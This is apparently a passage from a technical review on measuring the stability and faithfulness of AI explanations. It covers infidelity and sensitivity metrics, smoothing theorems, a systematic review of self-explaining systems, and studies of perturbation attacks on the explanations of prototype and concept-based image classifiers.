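Yeh and colleagues answer their own objections by pairing sensitivity with a second score, infidelity. It measures how badly an explanation predicts what happens to the output after a substantial change to the input. In the notation of the previous section:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot E(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

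Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation implies and the change that actually occurs, so lower is better. The tester chooses which input changes $I$ to average over, such as blanking out part of an image. The implied change, $I \cdot E(x)$, is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its score in the explanation $E(x)$. The actual change is $f(x) - f(x - I)$. A constant explanation usually has high infidelity, because the same scores rarely fit every input.

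A made-up function from their appendix shows how the two scores interact. Applied to loans, its inputs could be income and savings in thousands of dollars, and its output a credit score. The score rises with income alone for some applicants and with savings alone for others, and these groups alternate in narrow bands. An applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 11.9 scores 16, and one with the same income and savings of 12.1 scores 16.1. Although the score barely changes, the gradient, which gives the slope for each feature, jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it attributes the first applicant's score entirely to income and the second's entirely to savings.

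If the savings rise by 4, both scores rise by 2. The first gradient implies no rise and the second implies a rise of 4, so each has an infidelity of 4 for this change. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), implies the correct rise of 2.

Smoothing generalizes this averaging by computing the explanation for many inputs near $x$ and taking a weighted average of the results. SmoothGrad does this with gradients. Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about smoothing.

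The first is that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation is never higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at the surrounding points. Smoothing therefore reduces the effect of an isolated jump, but the theorem guarantees no improvement if the original explanation is equally sensitive at all the surrounding points.

The second theorem limits the infidelity of the smoothed explanation:

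$$\mathrm{INFD}_{\text{smoothed}}(x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{the original's average infidelity near } x$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to the change $I$ varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the errors the explanations there make in predicting it. $C_2$, which can't exceed 1, is small if the errors of neighbouring explanations cancel out, as −2 and +2 did in the example. Averaging makes an explanation more faithful if both terms are small.

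The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but that condition is too loose. The proof divides by $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, which is valid only if this quantity is positive, so the bound is informative only when $C_1$ is below 1/4. At 0.71 the quantity is about −0.68, and the formula would require an average of squares to be negative. Even when $C_1$ is below 1/4, the bound guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood's average only if $C_2$ is less than $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. If $C_1$ is 0.04, $C_2$ has to be below 0.6, and if $C_1$ is 0.16, it has to be below 0.2. Both constants are maxima over all inputs, so a single input that makes either one too large can void the guarantee for the rest.

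The theorem therefore shows that smoothing can help, but whether it helps a given network has to be tested. Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on 50 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) and ImageNet (photographs). Here, a "local" explanation is the gradient itself, and a "global" one is the gradient multiplied by the input.

| Gradient explanation | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
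|---|---|---|
| MNIST, local | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, global | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, global | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, global | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

On MNIST, both scores improved greatly. On ImageNet, sensitivity halved but infidelity barely changed. On CIFAR-10, smoothing did not improve the gradient's sensitivity, and the smoothed score of 1.15 is poor. Yeh and colleagues rescaled every explanation to length 1 before comparing them, so two unrelated explanations would differ by about 1.41. In the worst cases their sampling found, the smoothed explanations of nearly identical pictures were closer to unrelated than to identical.

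The amount of smoothing matters too. As the neighbourhood widened from 0.1 to 2.0 in an MNIST experiment, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Anyone who chose the width by sensitivity alone would pick the widest neighbourhood available and get an explanation that is nearly the same for every input.

A small experiment with people suggests that better scores need not make an explanation more useful. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on images that combined a picture of a bird or frog with a caption. One relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and 16 people tried to tell from the explanations which was which. Smoothing cut the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, the same as guessing. Participants were 88% accurate with an explanation designed to minimise infidelity when one half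 of the image changes, but it had an advantage because they had to say which half mattered.

### This decision or the average of its neighbours?

A smoothed explanation of one loan refusal depends on how the model treats many applications nobody submitted. In the example with income and savings, smoothing over a very wide neighbourhood gives a gradient of about (0.5, 0.5) for every applicant. That is the right guide for someone who might save another $4,000. But if the applicant with savings of 11.9 adds only $50, the score doesn't change, as the original gradient correctly implies and the smoothed one does not.

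An explanation's infidelity depends on which input changes the tester averages over. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient has the lowest possible infidelity for vanishingly small changes to single features, while the Shapley values behind SHAP have the lowest for a particular way of removing features at random, so neither is more faithful in every case. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. In their view, the tension is between fidelity to the model at the input itself and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood.

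That distinction helps explain results that seem to conflict. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents MeTFA, a smoothing method that approximates the median explanation over randomly altered copies of the input. MeTFA slightly lowered the usual faithfulness scores for some explanation methods, but it significantly raised "robust" versions of those scores, which take nearby inputs into account. Subhash and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues (2020), who found that averaging drastically reduced faithfulness.

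In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) treat a smoothed explanation as an exact account of a different model, an implicit surrogate that nobody trained or tested. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the slopes of the original model and those of the surrogate. Since they can't observe the surrogate directly, they estimate the gap from how much a method reduces fine-grained detail in the explanation image. For a ReLU network trained on photographs, SmoothGrad reduced this detail from 0.390 to 0.286, an estimated gap of 0.104. For two large networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated gaps were only 0.017 and 0.001. The estimate measures detail within single explanations, so it doesn't show how much explanations vary between inputs.

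The difference between the model and its surrogate can matter to a refused applicant. Suppose an applicant earns $31,000 and the model with the $30,000 threshold refuses them because of a short employment record. Many of the imaginary neighbours earn less than $30,000, so a smoothed explanation could cite income, which played no part in this refusal. An analyst studying how the lender treats similar applicants might reasonably prefer the smoothed version. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) likewise holds that the right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task.

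### Making the model smoother instead

If the instability lies in the model, one can change the model and then explain it without averaging. Mehrpanah and colleagues retrained their network with a rounded-off version of the ReLU. The retrained network's plain gradient had a detail score of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad's score on the original network. Its explanation gap was zero by definition, since a plain gradient involves no surrogate. The experiment shows that a network can have simple explanations without a surrogate, but getting them required replacing the original model.

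Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove a general link between smooth models and robust explanations. They call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if, for random pairs of inputs no more than $r$ apart,

$$P\big(|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This is Lipschitz continuity with constant $L$, except that a share of up to $\alpha$ of the pairs may exceed the limit. The corresponding measure for explanations, "astuteness", is the probability that the explanations of two similar inputs differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs.

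Their theorems derive the explanation's astuteness from a limit on how much the model's output changes between nearby inputs. A method that removes one feature at a time scores each feature by the difference between two outputs. If each output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, the score changes by at most $2L$ times that distance. Combining $d$ features multiplies this by at most $\sqrt{d}$, so astuteness is at least $1 - \alpha$ for $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}L$. The same $\lambda$ holds for SHAP, which averages many such differences, but the guaranteed probability is somewhat lower because SHAP also depends on how the model behaves when several features are missing.

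The guarantee is loose. With 25 features and $L = 1$, it allows the explanation to change ten times as much as the input. But when Khan and colleagues trained the same network with no limit, a mild limit and a strict limit on its slopes, the results followed the predicted direction. The stricter the limit, the smaller the $\lambda$ at which all pairs of similar inputs had similar explanations.

These theorems do not cover gradients. In the income-and-savings example, the score never changes faster than its inputs, yet the gradient flips completely. An explanation that sets each feature to zero in turn would give (10, 6) for the first applicant and (10, 6.1) for the second, which is as steady as the theorem requires. The theorems also do not cover reasons that a language model writes in words, since these are not differences between outputs. The model's stated reasons could therefore vary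 even when its loan decisions hardly do.

The constant-explanation objection also applies to smoother models. If a lender gave everybody the same credit score, its model would be perfectly smooth and its SHAP explanations would never change. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that robustness can conflict with correctness, and they treat robustness as only one part of a trustworthy explanation.

### Why a test has to measure both properties

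One existing check for responsiveness changes the model instead of the input. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random values and sees whether the explanation changes substantially. If the explanation doesn't change substantially, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, failed this check.

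Yeh and colleagues randomised only the final layer. The rank correlation between the gradient explanations before and after was 0.17, so the explanations had changed a good deal. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlation was 0.57, and smoothing raised it to 0.62. Some similarity is legitimate because the earlier layers were intact. But a reader who sees only which pixels are brightest would have trouble telling the trained network from the partly random one.

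The corresponding test for a system that explains itself uses two sets of inputs, one in which the reasons stay the same and one in which they change. The tester counts how often the explanation stays the same in the first set (stability) and how often it changes in the second (responsiveness). The fixed letter about income would score 100% for stability and 0% for responsiveness. A system that picked one of ten reasons at random would score about 10% for stability and 90% for responsiveness.

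The two scores add up to 100% in both cases, as they do for any system that is equally likely to change its explanation whether or not the reasons have changed. Only a total above 100% suggests that the explanation tracks the reasons at all. The fixed letter would rank first on stability alone, and the random one on responsiveness alone. Even a system with a high total could detect that something relevant had changed and still name the wrong factor.

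Deciding whether an explanation should change is harder than scoring whether it did. The experiment by Ju and colleagues shows that an unchanged decision does not guarantee unchanged reasons, so a tester should also check whether raising, say, the income has the same effect on the model's output at both inputs. The tester should make the same check before penalising an explanation for staying the same. If a lender's model adds the same number of points per dollar of income for every applicant, an explanation that always gives that number is correct.

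## How rarely is robustness measured in self-explaining systems, and why?

Few researchers have counted how often a system's explanations change, though doing so takes no special equipment. Beyer and colleagues reviewed self-explaining technical systems in a paper published in June 2026 and found none whose builders had measured the robustness of its explanations. They also found that researchers in explainable AI as a whole measured robustness less often than other qualities. However, the finding about self-explaining systems rests on only 24 papers, and 11 of those present a concept rather than a finished system.

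### How the review chose its papers

Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries for papers published between 2000 and April 2025. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "self-expla", "self-interpreta", "self-diagno" or "self-reflect", because researchers often use these terms interchangeably. It also had to contain the word "system" and a word beginning with "expla". They excluded papers about education, such as those on learning software.

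| Library | Papers found | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceDirect | 359 | 64 |
| IEEE Xplore | 117 | 35 |
| ACM Digital Library | 20 | 6 |
| Springer Nature Link (computer science only) | 11 | 0 |
| **Total** | **507** | **105** |

Two of the reviewers independently read the titles, abstracts and keywords, which left 154 papers. Reading the full texts reduced these to 105. The most common reason for dropping a paper at that stage was that it described no explanation.

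The search by Beyer and colleagues probably missed relevant work. Most of the papers came from ScienceDirect, where the search spelled out five terms but not "self-explaining". The Springer search put wildcards inside quotation marks, which may be why it found only 11 papers. They also did not search the preprint server arXiv or the proceedings of NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL, three conferences that publish much of the research on neural networks and language models.

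### Which systems counted as self-explaining

Of the 105 papers, 24 met the review's definition of self-explainability, which requires a system to give reasons for its behaviour at runtime and not just a ranking of features. This excluded every method based on LIME or SHAP, and most heatmaps. A doctor can see from a heatmap which pixels of a scan mattered but still has to work out how they lead to the diagnosis. Decision trees qualified only if the system had an additional component for explaining them. Three of the papers that did not meet the definition were about self-explaining neural networks, including one on predicting deaths in intensive care.

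Beyer and colleagues also propose six levels of self-explainability, modelled on the levels of autonomy used for vehicles and other machines. Each level includes the abilities of those below it.

| Level | What the system can do | Built systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no explanation that meets the definition | Not applicable |
| 1 | Has an explanation of its behaviour that someone can access at runtime | 8 |
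| 2 | Recognises behaviour that needs explaining, and explains it unprompted | 5 |
| 3 | Tailors explanations to different groups, such as users and developers | 0 |
| 4 | Adapts explanations to individual needs and elaborates on request | 0 |
| 5 | Explains all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group | 0 |

The definition does not require a system to decide for itself when to explain. That ability starts at level 2, the first level that Beyer and colleagues call "self-explainability". They call level 1 "SX-ready", meaning that a system needs only small changes to become self-explaining. The review found only five built systems at level 2 or above: a smart home, a model car, a driving simulator, an aircraft assembly line and a detector of camouflaged objects. Some of these are only proofs of concept.

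The 11 concept papers target higher levels. The review places one of them, the MAB-EX framework, at level 4 in its text but at level 3 in its table.

Researchers have not yet built systems above level 2, where explanations would have more legitimate reasons to vary. A level-3 ferry might tell its engineer about a faulty sensor and its passengers about a short delay. At level 4, its explanation could also depend on what a passenger had already asked. Robustness would be harder to test at these levels because a tester would have to separate intended differences from unwanted ones. At levels 1 and 2, a tester can change the input slightly and compare the two explanations directly, but researchers have not done this.

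### What the papers measured instead

Across the 105 papers, researchers mostly evaluated things such as an explanation's similarity to a baseline, comprehensiveness, complexity, readability and coherence. They also measured faithfulness, accuracy, efficiency and effectiveness (often, whether the explanation helps people with a task). They measured sensitivity and stability less often.

The papers on self-explaining systems measured effectiveness, accuracy, fidelity, completeness, informativeness and efficiency, but not robustness. In one of them, a language model judges whether a web address is harmless or part of a phishing scam and justifies its answer in at most forty words. The researchers evaluated how readable and coherent the answers were. The model could do well on both and still give a completely different reason if someone added a harmless tracking code to the same address.

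The review uses only the thickness of lines in a diagram to show how common each kind of evaluation was, so "less often" can't be turned into a percentage.

### What other reviews have counted

Other reviews do give numbers, though mostly for post-hoc explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers papers on explanation methods from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) covers papers that apply such methods to a practical problem. Two newer reviews each cover a single field. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* covers models that classify tumours from several kinds of biological data, and *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks* covers software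 that detects attacks on internet-connected devices.

| Review | Papers | What the count includes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 361 | Stability under slight input changes | 19 | 5.3% |
| *What's meant by explainable model* | 187 | Stability | 5 | 2.7% |
| *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks* | 129 | Any rigorous measure, such as faithfulness or stability | 5 | 3.9% |
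| *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* | 59 | Stability, fidelity or robustness | 1 | 1.7% |

The last two rows also include other qualities, so the share that tested robustness may be even lower. But only 22 of the 59 breast cancer studies used an explicit post-hoc method, so many of the rest may have had little to test.

Researchers are much more likely to check whether an explanation looks right than whether it is stable. In Nauta and colleagues' sample, 62 papers compared explanations with what experts already knew, more than three times the number that tested stability. In 117 of the 129 intrusion-detection studies, the researchers evaluated the explanations only by inspecting them. These checks measure plausibility, so a lender's system whose explanation switches from income to age would pass both times.

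Evaluation of any kind used to be rarer. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support*, found that only 21.5% of studies presenting an explanation technique or tool evaluated it beyond toy examples. Their sample goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. In the later sample of Nauta and colleagues, 58% of the papers that introduced a method evaluated it quantitatively, but a third offered only hand-picked examples. Medicine seems to lag. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* covers 30 studies, of which 10 did no more than compare their explanations informally with earlier findings, and 12 did not analyse them at all.

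Even a paper that reports "stability" may not have tested what happens when an input changes. According to *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline*, three studies checked whether the same features stayed important across folds, which are different splits of the data into training and test sets. This helps judge a scientific finding, but it would not show whether one trained model gives an applicant a different reason when the spacing in their postcode changes.

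Large studies devoted to stability also came late. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) describe their study as the first systematic, large-scale study of stability for popular "global" interpretations of tabular data. Global interpretations describe a whole model or dataset instead of a single decision. The study appeared seven years after Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published their robustness score.

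### How far the finding of zero reaches

Robustness tests are so rare that finding none among a handful of systems is unsurprising. If builders of self-explaining systems tested robustness as often as the researchers in Nauta and colleagues' sample, or 5.3% of the time, there would still be about a 50% chance that none of the 13 built systems had been tested. Showing with 95% confidence that self-explanations are tested less often than other explanations would require at least 56 built systems, none of them tested. This is only a rough guide, since the two samples differ in period and subject, but it means that the review doesn't establish that self-explanations are especially neglected.

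The finding does not extend to every system called self-explaining. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists stability as a standard part of evaluating these networks and gives several ways to measure it. *Tell me why* (2025) reports stability scores for a self-explaining image classifier, and *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) includes stability in a benchmark for explanations that point to typical examples. The 19 papers that Nauta and colleagues list under stability include the one in which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced their self-explaining networks.

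The definition does not exclude language models, however. A model that gives reasons with its answer is explaining its behaviour at runtime, and the phishing detector was accepted at level 1. Most of the relevant research was outside the libraries and search terms that Beyer and colleagues used. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) lists consistency across similar examples as one of three established ways to evaluate natural-language explanations, and cites work on it from 2020.

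The review supports only the narrower claim that, in the engineering literature it searched, nobody had reported a robustness test of a self-explaining vehicle, smart home or similar system by April 2025.

### Why researchers seldom measure it

The best-documented reason robustness is rarely measured is the shortage of working systems. Eleven of the 24 papers are concept papers, which have no explanations to compare. Even the researchers who built a system were often trying to show that it could explain itself at all.

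A second documented cause is the belief that some systems need no evaluation. Nauta and colleagues found that some researchers skipped quantitative tests because they considered their model's architecture inherently interpretable. This belief is especially tempting with a self-explaining network, whose explanations can be unstable even though the network computes its predictions from them.

Beyer and colleagues also found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations. Researchers choose whatever measures seem to suit their case, and 22 of the 105 papers name better evaluation as future work. The lack of a standard makes results hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why researchers test robustness less often than faithfulness, which has no agreed measure either. One likely reason, though the review doesn't give it, is that a robustness score does little to promote a new system. Most readers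 can appreciate a convincing example but don't know what to make of a max-sensitivity of 0.141. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 papers that propose ways to evaluate explanations and found that few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score.

Their review also suggests that a lack of measures doesn't explain why robustness is rarely measured. It lists 19 papers that propose ways to compare explanations of neighbouring inputs, and 10 that propose deliberate attacks on explanations. By comparison, 119 propose checking an explanation against a known or expected answer.

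The computing time needed for repeated runs may be another reason robustness is rarely measured, but the evidence for this is indirect. Dembinsky and colleagues note that every measure of whether similar inputs get similar explanations requires altering either the inputs or the model. An explanation's length, by contrast, can be measured from the explanation alone. In the intrusion-detection review, 21 of the 129 studies list computational demands as a drawback of explanations, but they refer to running explanations on small devices, not testing them beforehand. SHAP can take hundreds of milliseconds per explanation in such systems. At 0.3 seconds each, explaining 50 altered copies of each of 100 inputs would take 25 minutes, which is hardly prohibitive. Computing time also hasn't stopped researchers from developing faithfulness tests that alter the input, which 75 of the 362 papers propose.

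Physical systems are harder to test repeatedly. A ferry can't make the same approach to a dock twice in exactly the same wind and traffic, so its builders would need a simulator or recorded sensor data.

The difficulty of comparing texts may also discourage testing, since self-explaining systems give their reasons in words more often than other explainable systems do. Two explanations can give the same reason in different words, or opposite reasons in nearly the same words. *LExT* (2025) criticises common measures of similarity in meaning for neglecting consistency and robustness to reworded prompts. Of the 41 groups of measures that Dembinsky and colleagues identified, only two had documented use on natural-language explanations, though one of those compares explanations of neighbouring inputs.

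This difficulty applies mainly to language models, which can word a reason in many ways. Several of the systems that Beyer and colleagues reviewed use fixed sentence patterns or a fixed list of causes. For the model car, a tester could ignore the wording and check whether slightly changing the sensor data makes the system pick a different cause from its list.

Finally, some explanations are supposed to vary with the person receiving them. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) includes this in its basic requirement that a system be explainable for a particular target group in a particular context. Four of the 24 papers on self-explaining systems name individual explanations as future work. Researchers may therefore see variation as a goal and not as a fault to look for. But none of the built systems tailors its explanations to different groups, so this doesn't justify the lack of tests so far.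 Later systems that do tailor them can still be tested if the audience is kept fixed. For example, a ferry might tell its engineer that it slowed down because of a radar echo, and tell its passengers that there is another boat ahead. A tester can check separately whether each message stays the same after a trivial change in the radar signal.

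## Are neural networks built to explain themselves robust?

Designers and critics of self-explaining neural networks have tested robustness since 2018, unlike builders of self-explaining vehicles and smart homes. They found that one part of an explanation can stay stable while another changes, and that some published scores measure only the stable part.

### How the 2018 network works

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola started from a linear model, which multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight that is the same for every applicant, then adds up the results. Anyone can see how much each fact contributed, but a linear model is too simple for tasks such as recognising images.

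They loosened it in two steps. First, a neural network chooses new weights for each input. Second, another network replaces the raw facts or pixels with a few concepts. The prediction is then

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present in the input $x$, $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept for this input, and $k$ is the number of concepts. Nobody labels the concepts in advance. During training, a further network has to rebuild the input from them, which forces them to keep the relevant information.

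The training penalty, which discourages very different weights for similar inputs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \left\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\mathsf T} J_x^h(x) \right\|$$

Here $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the slope of the prediction with respect to each input, and $J_x^h(x)$ contains the slopes of the concepts. If the weights were constant, the two terms would be equal and the penalty would be zero. By the product rule, the difference between them is $\sum_i h_i(x) \nabla_x \theta_i(x)$, the part of the prediction's slope that comes from changes in the weights.

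This formula doesn't penalize concepts that change quickly. It also adds up the changes in the weights before measuring them, so opposite changes can cancel. Suppose a lender's network has one concept for low income and one for age, both present at strength 1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3. If changing the spacing in a postcode gradually moved the weights to 0.3 and 0.6, the refusal score would stay at 0.9 and the penalty for that change would be zero, even though the main reason for refusal would have switched from income to age.

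### What the penalty achieved and what it cost

The penalty made the weights more stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared their network with LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods, using a version of the local Lipschitz estimate (the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input, among nearby inputs). Their network's explanations were consistently and substantially more stable than those from the other methods.

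That comparison is fair on the tabular datasets, where the concepts were simply the input features, so the ratio had the same meaning for every method. The search for worst cases used gradients for the self-explaining network and limited trial and error for LIME and SHAP. Gradient search is usually more effective, so this difference would have worked against the network. The comparison is doubtful with learned concepts, because the network's ratio divided the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, while the ratio for the other methods divided by the change in the pixels, so the two are in different units.

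One of their examples concerns two people in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants who differ only in whether the record lists them as African American. With the penalty, the two got similar weights. An effect of race could still show up, because race is one of the inputs that the weights multiply. If its weight were large, its contribution would differ between the two people.

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting, which is about 130 errors instead of 89 on a test set of 10,000 digits. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, stability traded off against accuracy, but the penalty often improved accuracy too, probably because it discouraged overfitting. These benchmarks are small and easy by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy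 a large model would lose.

### Steady weights, moving concepts

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited the first gap. They trained the same kind of network with 12 concepts and searched for small pixel changes that would alter the concepts but not the prediction. In one case they altered a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9, and the weights hardly changed.

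The same thing happened across the test set. The concepts of an altered image were typically closer to those of some image of a different digit than the concepts of two ordinary images of the same digit were to each other. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, so the alterations were not tiny, but a person could still read the digits.

The original stability score cannot detect this failure and may improve when it occurs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define the explanation as concepts and weights together, but their score measures only the change in the weights, divided by the change in the concepts. If the weights move by 0.05 and the concepts by 0.1, the ratio is 0.5. If the concepts move by 1 instead, the ratio drops to 0.05, and the explanation appears ten times more stable.

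The altered 9 also raises doubts about what the concepts contribute. The network still answered 9 when the concepts were like those of a 2 but the weights were those of a 9, so the weights seem to carry much of the information about which digit it is. Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to follow the concepts and could not explain why they didn't.

Their second target, PrototypeDL, is a clearer case. This network learns 15 prototypes, which people can view as images of typical digits. It measures the distance from the input to each prototype and combines the 15 distances using fixed weights. Because the weights never change, its official instability is exactly zero for every input. Yet altering an image of a 2 changed the distances as follows, while the network still answered 2:

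| Prototype | Distance from the original 2 | Distance from the altered 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 | **0.23** | 1.29 |
| Second 2 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| Closer of the two 0s | 1.10 | **0.94** |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

A user who sees only the nearest prototype would conclude that the network called the image a 2 because it looks like a 0. Zheng and colleagues list distances for five altered digits. Four ended up nearest to a prototype of the wrong digit, and the fifth, a 7, stayed nearest to a prototype of a 7.

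The full list of distances is less absurd because it shows that the altered 2 is far from every prototype, including the 0, with distances between 0.94 and 1.63. The original image was close to a prototype of a 2, and the alteration mainly pushed it away from both prototypes of that digit. A display that included the distances would show that nothing matched well. So, for the same network and input, whether users are misled or warned can depend on how much of the explanation they see.

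A robustness score therefore has to cover the whole explanation the user receives. If the display ranks concepts by their contribution, the tester should compare the products $\theta_i(x) h_i(x)$. If it names the nearest prototype, the tester should check whether that prototype changes. Zheng and colleagues suggest making the concepts themselves more stable by including altered images in training or by limiting how fast the concepts can change with the input, as the original design tried to do for the weights.

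### Do prototypes keep pointing to the same part?

Later prototype networks compare parts of an image instead of the whole. ProtoPNet, the first of these part-prototype networks, might classify a bird by matching one patch to a typical wing of the species and another to a typical head. Its explanation shows which patch matched which prototype.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced a stability score for such explanations. They used CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs in which people have marked up to 15 body parts. For each prototype, they find the best-matching point in a photograph, draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around it and list the body parts inside. Then they add random noise to the photograph and repeat the process. The score is

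$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|I_j|} \sum_{x \in I_j} \mathbb{1}\{o_j(x) = o_j(x + \xi)\}$$

where $M$ is the number of prototypes, $I_j$ is the set of test images of the species that prototype $j$ belongs to, $o_j(x)$ is the list of body parts in the box, and $\xi$ is the noise. The term in braces counts as 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they are not. A score of 60% means that a prototype still points to the same part or parts 60% of the time, on average.

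If the box shifts slightly and loses the beak, the score counts that as a complete failure, even if the box still contains the eye. Yet a prototype that always matches the same patch of sky counts as perfectly stable, because both lists are empty. Huang and colleagues therefore also report a consistency score, the share of prototypes that point to the same body part in at least 80% of the images of their species. A prototype stuck on the sky would not count as consistent. Neither score measures whether the noise changed the prediction.

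The table shows the range of results across five backbones, the standard image networks on which the prototype networks are built. The last row comes from *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024).

| Network | Stability (%) | Consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 19.8–28.9 | 10.0–21.5 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8–60.4 | 15.1–31.6 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 55.3–62.7 | 32.4–48.5 | 78.4–82.0 |
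| Deformable ProtoPNet | 53.5–64.7 | 39.9–61.4 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 58.2–67.5 | 46.8–63.1 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 63.5–72.1 | 56.5–72.0 | 82.5–86.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | 56.9–82.8 | 49.7–65.2 | 81.2–86.2 |

In the original ProtoPNet, noise changed the listed body parts more than 40% of the time on four of the five backbones. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this instability to deeper layers losing information about where things are in the image. They added a training term that makes the deep layers preserve the spatial pattern of the early ones. They also let each prototype count only towards its own species. On the ResNet34 backbone, the two changes together raised stability from 66.3% to 72.1%.

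Huang and colleagues found that, among networks with the same backbone, the more accurate ones generally had more stable prototypes. But measuring accuracy can't replace testing stability. When they used a backbone trained on nature photographs, ProtoPool's accuracy rose to 85.5%, but its stability was only 45.8%, lower than its stability on any of the five backbones in the table.

Tan and colleagues instead trained an ordinary classifier first and then split its final layer into prototypes that add up to it exactly, which leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. Stability reached 82.8% on one backbone, but on VGG19 it was 56.9%, below the original ProtoPNet's 60.4%. The explanation is post-hoc in the sense that they construct it after training, but the finished model does compute its predictions from the prototypes.

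Newer work has not improved much on these figures. *OPAL* (2026) reports 75.9% stability and 50.5% consistency for its own network, which ranked second on both measures among the networks it compared. It used five image datasets but could compute these scores only on CUB, a bird dataset and the only one of the five with marked body parts. The need for hand-labelled parts helps explain why results on birds dominate this research.

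Two papers work around the shortage of labels. *Tell me why* adapts the score to FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts are known exactly. *From Confusion to Clarity* needs no part labels. It finds the nearest prototype before and after adding noise and measures the distance between the two. A check like this could have caught PrototypeDL's switch from a 2 to a 0 if the tester had deliberately searched for a change that causes it, since random noise might never do so.

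*Tell me why* also found that the prototypes shown to users often account for less than half of the prediction. Even a perfect stability score for those prototypes would leave most of what determines the prediction untested.

### Named concepts in noisy images

Concept bottleneck models use concepts that people can inspect, often named attributes such as a bird's wing colour, unlike the unnamed concepts of the 2018 network. The model scores the concepts and then combines the scores into a prediction using fixed weights. As with PrototypeDL, any instability in the explanation must therefore come from the concepts.

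Two studies of these models seem to disagree about robustness because they measured different things, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026). Sinha and colleagues (2023) looked at the concepts and reported that small, deliberate changes to an image could flip them while the output stayed the same. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) looked at the predictions and found that concept bottlenecks made them more resistant to weak and moderate attacks. Both findings can be true, but only the first is about explanation robustness.

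They also ran their own comparison, mostly of the models' predictions. On artificial bird images, a concept bottleneck model changed its answer more often than a standard classifier at every perturbation strength they tried, but only one of these differences was statistically significant. Under deliberate attack, the bottleneck model resisted general changes to the image better but was more vulnerable to changes aimed at its concepts.

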